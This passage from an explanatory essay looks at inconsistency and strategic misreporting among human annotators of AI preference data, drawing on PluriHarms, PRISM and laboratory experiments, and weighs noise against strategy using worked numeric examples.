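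In PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful requests were. The researchers picked out three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. An annotator's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave the maximum score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version.

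Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone gave clearly different scores to identical items. They judged that in 25 cases the content gave people nothing to have a preference about, as with the greeting. In 14, people seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For example, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like mistakes, and one like a genuine but unsettled view. These counts cover only inconsistent cases, so they don't show that most annotations are meaningless.

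Removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but this result rests on a less direct measure of inconsistency. For each annotator, the researchers compared the spread of scores within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread across random prompts. By this measure, someone who always rates a mild privacy question 10 and a dangerous one 90 can look inconsistent, while someone who rates everything about privacy 95 looks consistent. This may partly explain why the half of annotators classed as consistent gave harm scores 13 points higher on average.

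Removing any large group of annotators can also change close verdicts. In simulations that drew five annotators per prompt, using only the more consistent half reversed 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half reversed 11. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. The result shows that verdicts can depend heavily on whose answers a developer keeps, but it is weaker evidence that the people removed had no real preferences. As the researchers say, it is still unknown whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

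#### What would an honest answer be?

The definition of strategyproofness assumes that each labeler has a single true θ. If the annotator who gave the two reactor requests 100 and 0 was sincere both times, no single θ describes both answers unless it includes a feature for the wording. The developer then has no fixed preference against which to measure what that person would gain by lying. Social welfare has the same problem, since a policy that serves the person well according to one answer serves them badly according to the other.

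One response is to treat the variation as part of the preference, so that honesty means reporting whatever reaction the labeler has each time. This works reasonably well for the answer about Kanye West, where both reactions had a basis. It makes less sense when the variation comes from wording or the order of the options, because the model would then learn to respond to things nobody values.

Alternatively, a developer could define the true preference as what a person would say after reading carefully and thinking it over. This is a better guide to what people want, but ordinary comparisons don't measure it. A labeler might also move the policy closer to their considered view by misreporting their first reaction, and that report would count as a lie under strategyproofness.

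A more modest definition of honesty may be enough for studying incentives. Under this definition, an answer is honest if the labeler would have given the same one without knowing how the developer would use it. A strategyproof rule can aim for this kind of honesty even when people's opinions are unstable, though it can't make those opinions a sound basis for a policy.

### Is noise or strategy the larger problem?

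Wording can change a result when some labelers have no opinion. Suppose 80 of 100 labelers prefer y to x by 44 to 36, and the other 20 have no opinion. If those 20 choose at random, y should still win by about 54 to 46. If the wording leads 16 of them to pick x, x wins by 52 to 48. A majority vote between two outputs is strategyproof, but that gives no protection here because nobody is lying.

Now suppose all 100 have settled views, 55 preferring y by one point each and 45 preferring x by one point each, and the developer maximizes average reward. Suppose also that seven of them exaggerate threefold, close to the share who admitted to misreporting in the donation experiment. If the seven come from both sides in proportion, y still wins. If all seven support x, they add 14 points to its total and overcome y's lead of 10. A little exaggeration therefore matters mainly when it is concentrated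 on one side, as in an organized campaign.

In ordinary paid labeling, unstable and careless answers are probably a larger problem today than strategic misreporting. Researchers have measured them in real preference data, whereas the case that labelers misreport strategically rests mostly on theory and on experiments in other settings. Strategic misreporting could become more of a problem as more people care what a particular model says and learn how their answers affect it. In Puppe and Rollmann's laboratory experiment, when the outcome was the mean of the participants' reports, honest reports almost disappeared within five rounds.

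Screening out noisy annotators may also help people who answer strategically. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items and reviewing or excluding people whose answers don't match. But strategic labelers can easily be consistent, because they know which answer they want to give. When Ann answers honestly, she picks b 56% of the time, and two of her answers to the same question agree 51% of the time. If she exaggerates and picks b 92% of the time, they agree 85% of the time. A developer who screens only for consistency could therefore reject Ann when she is honest and keep her when she exaggerates.
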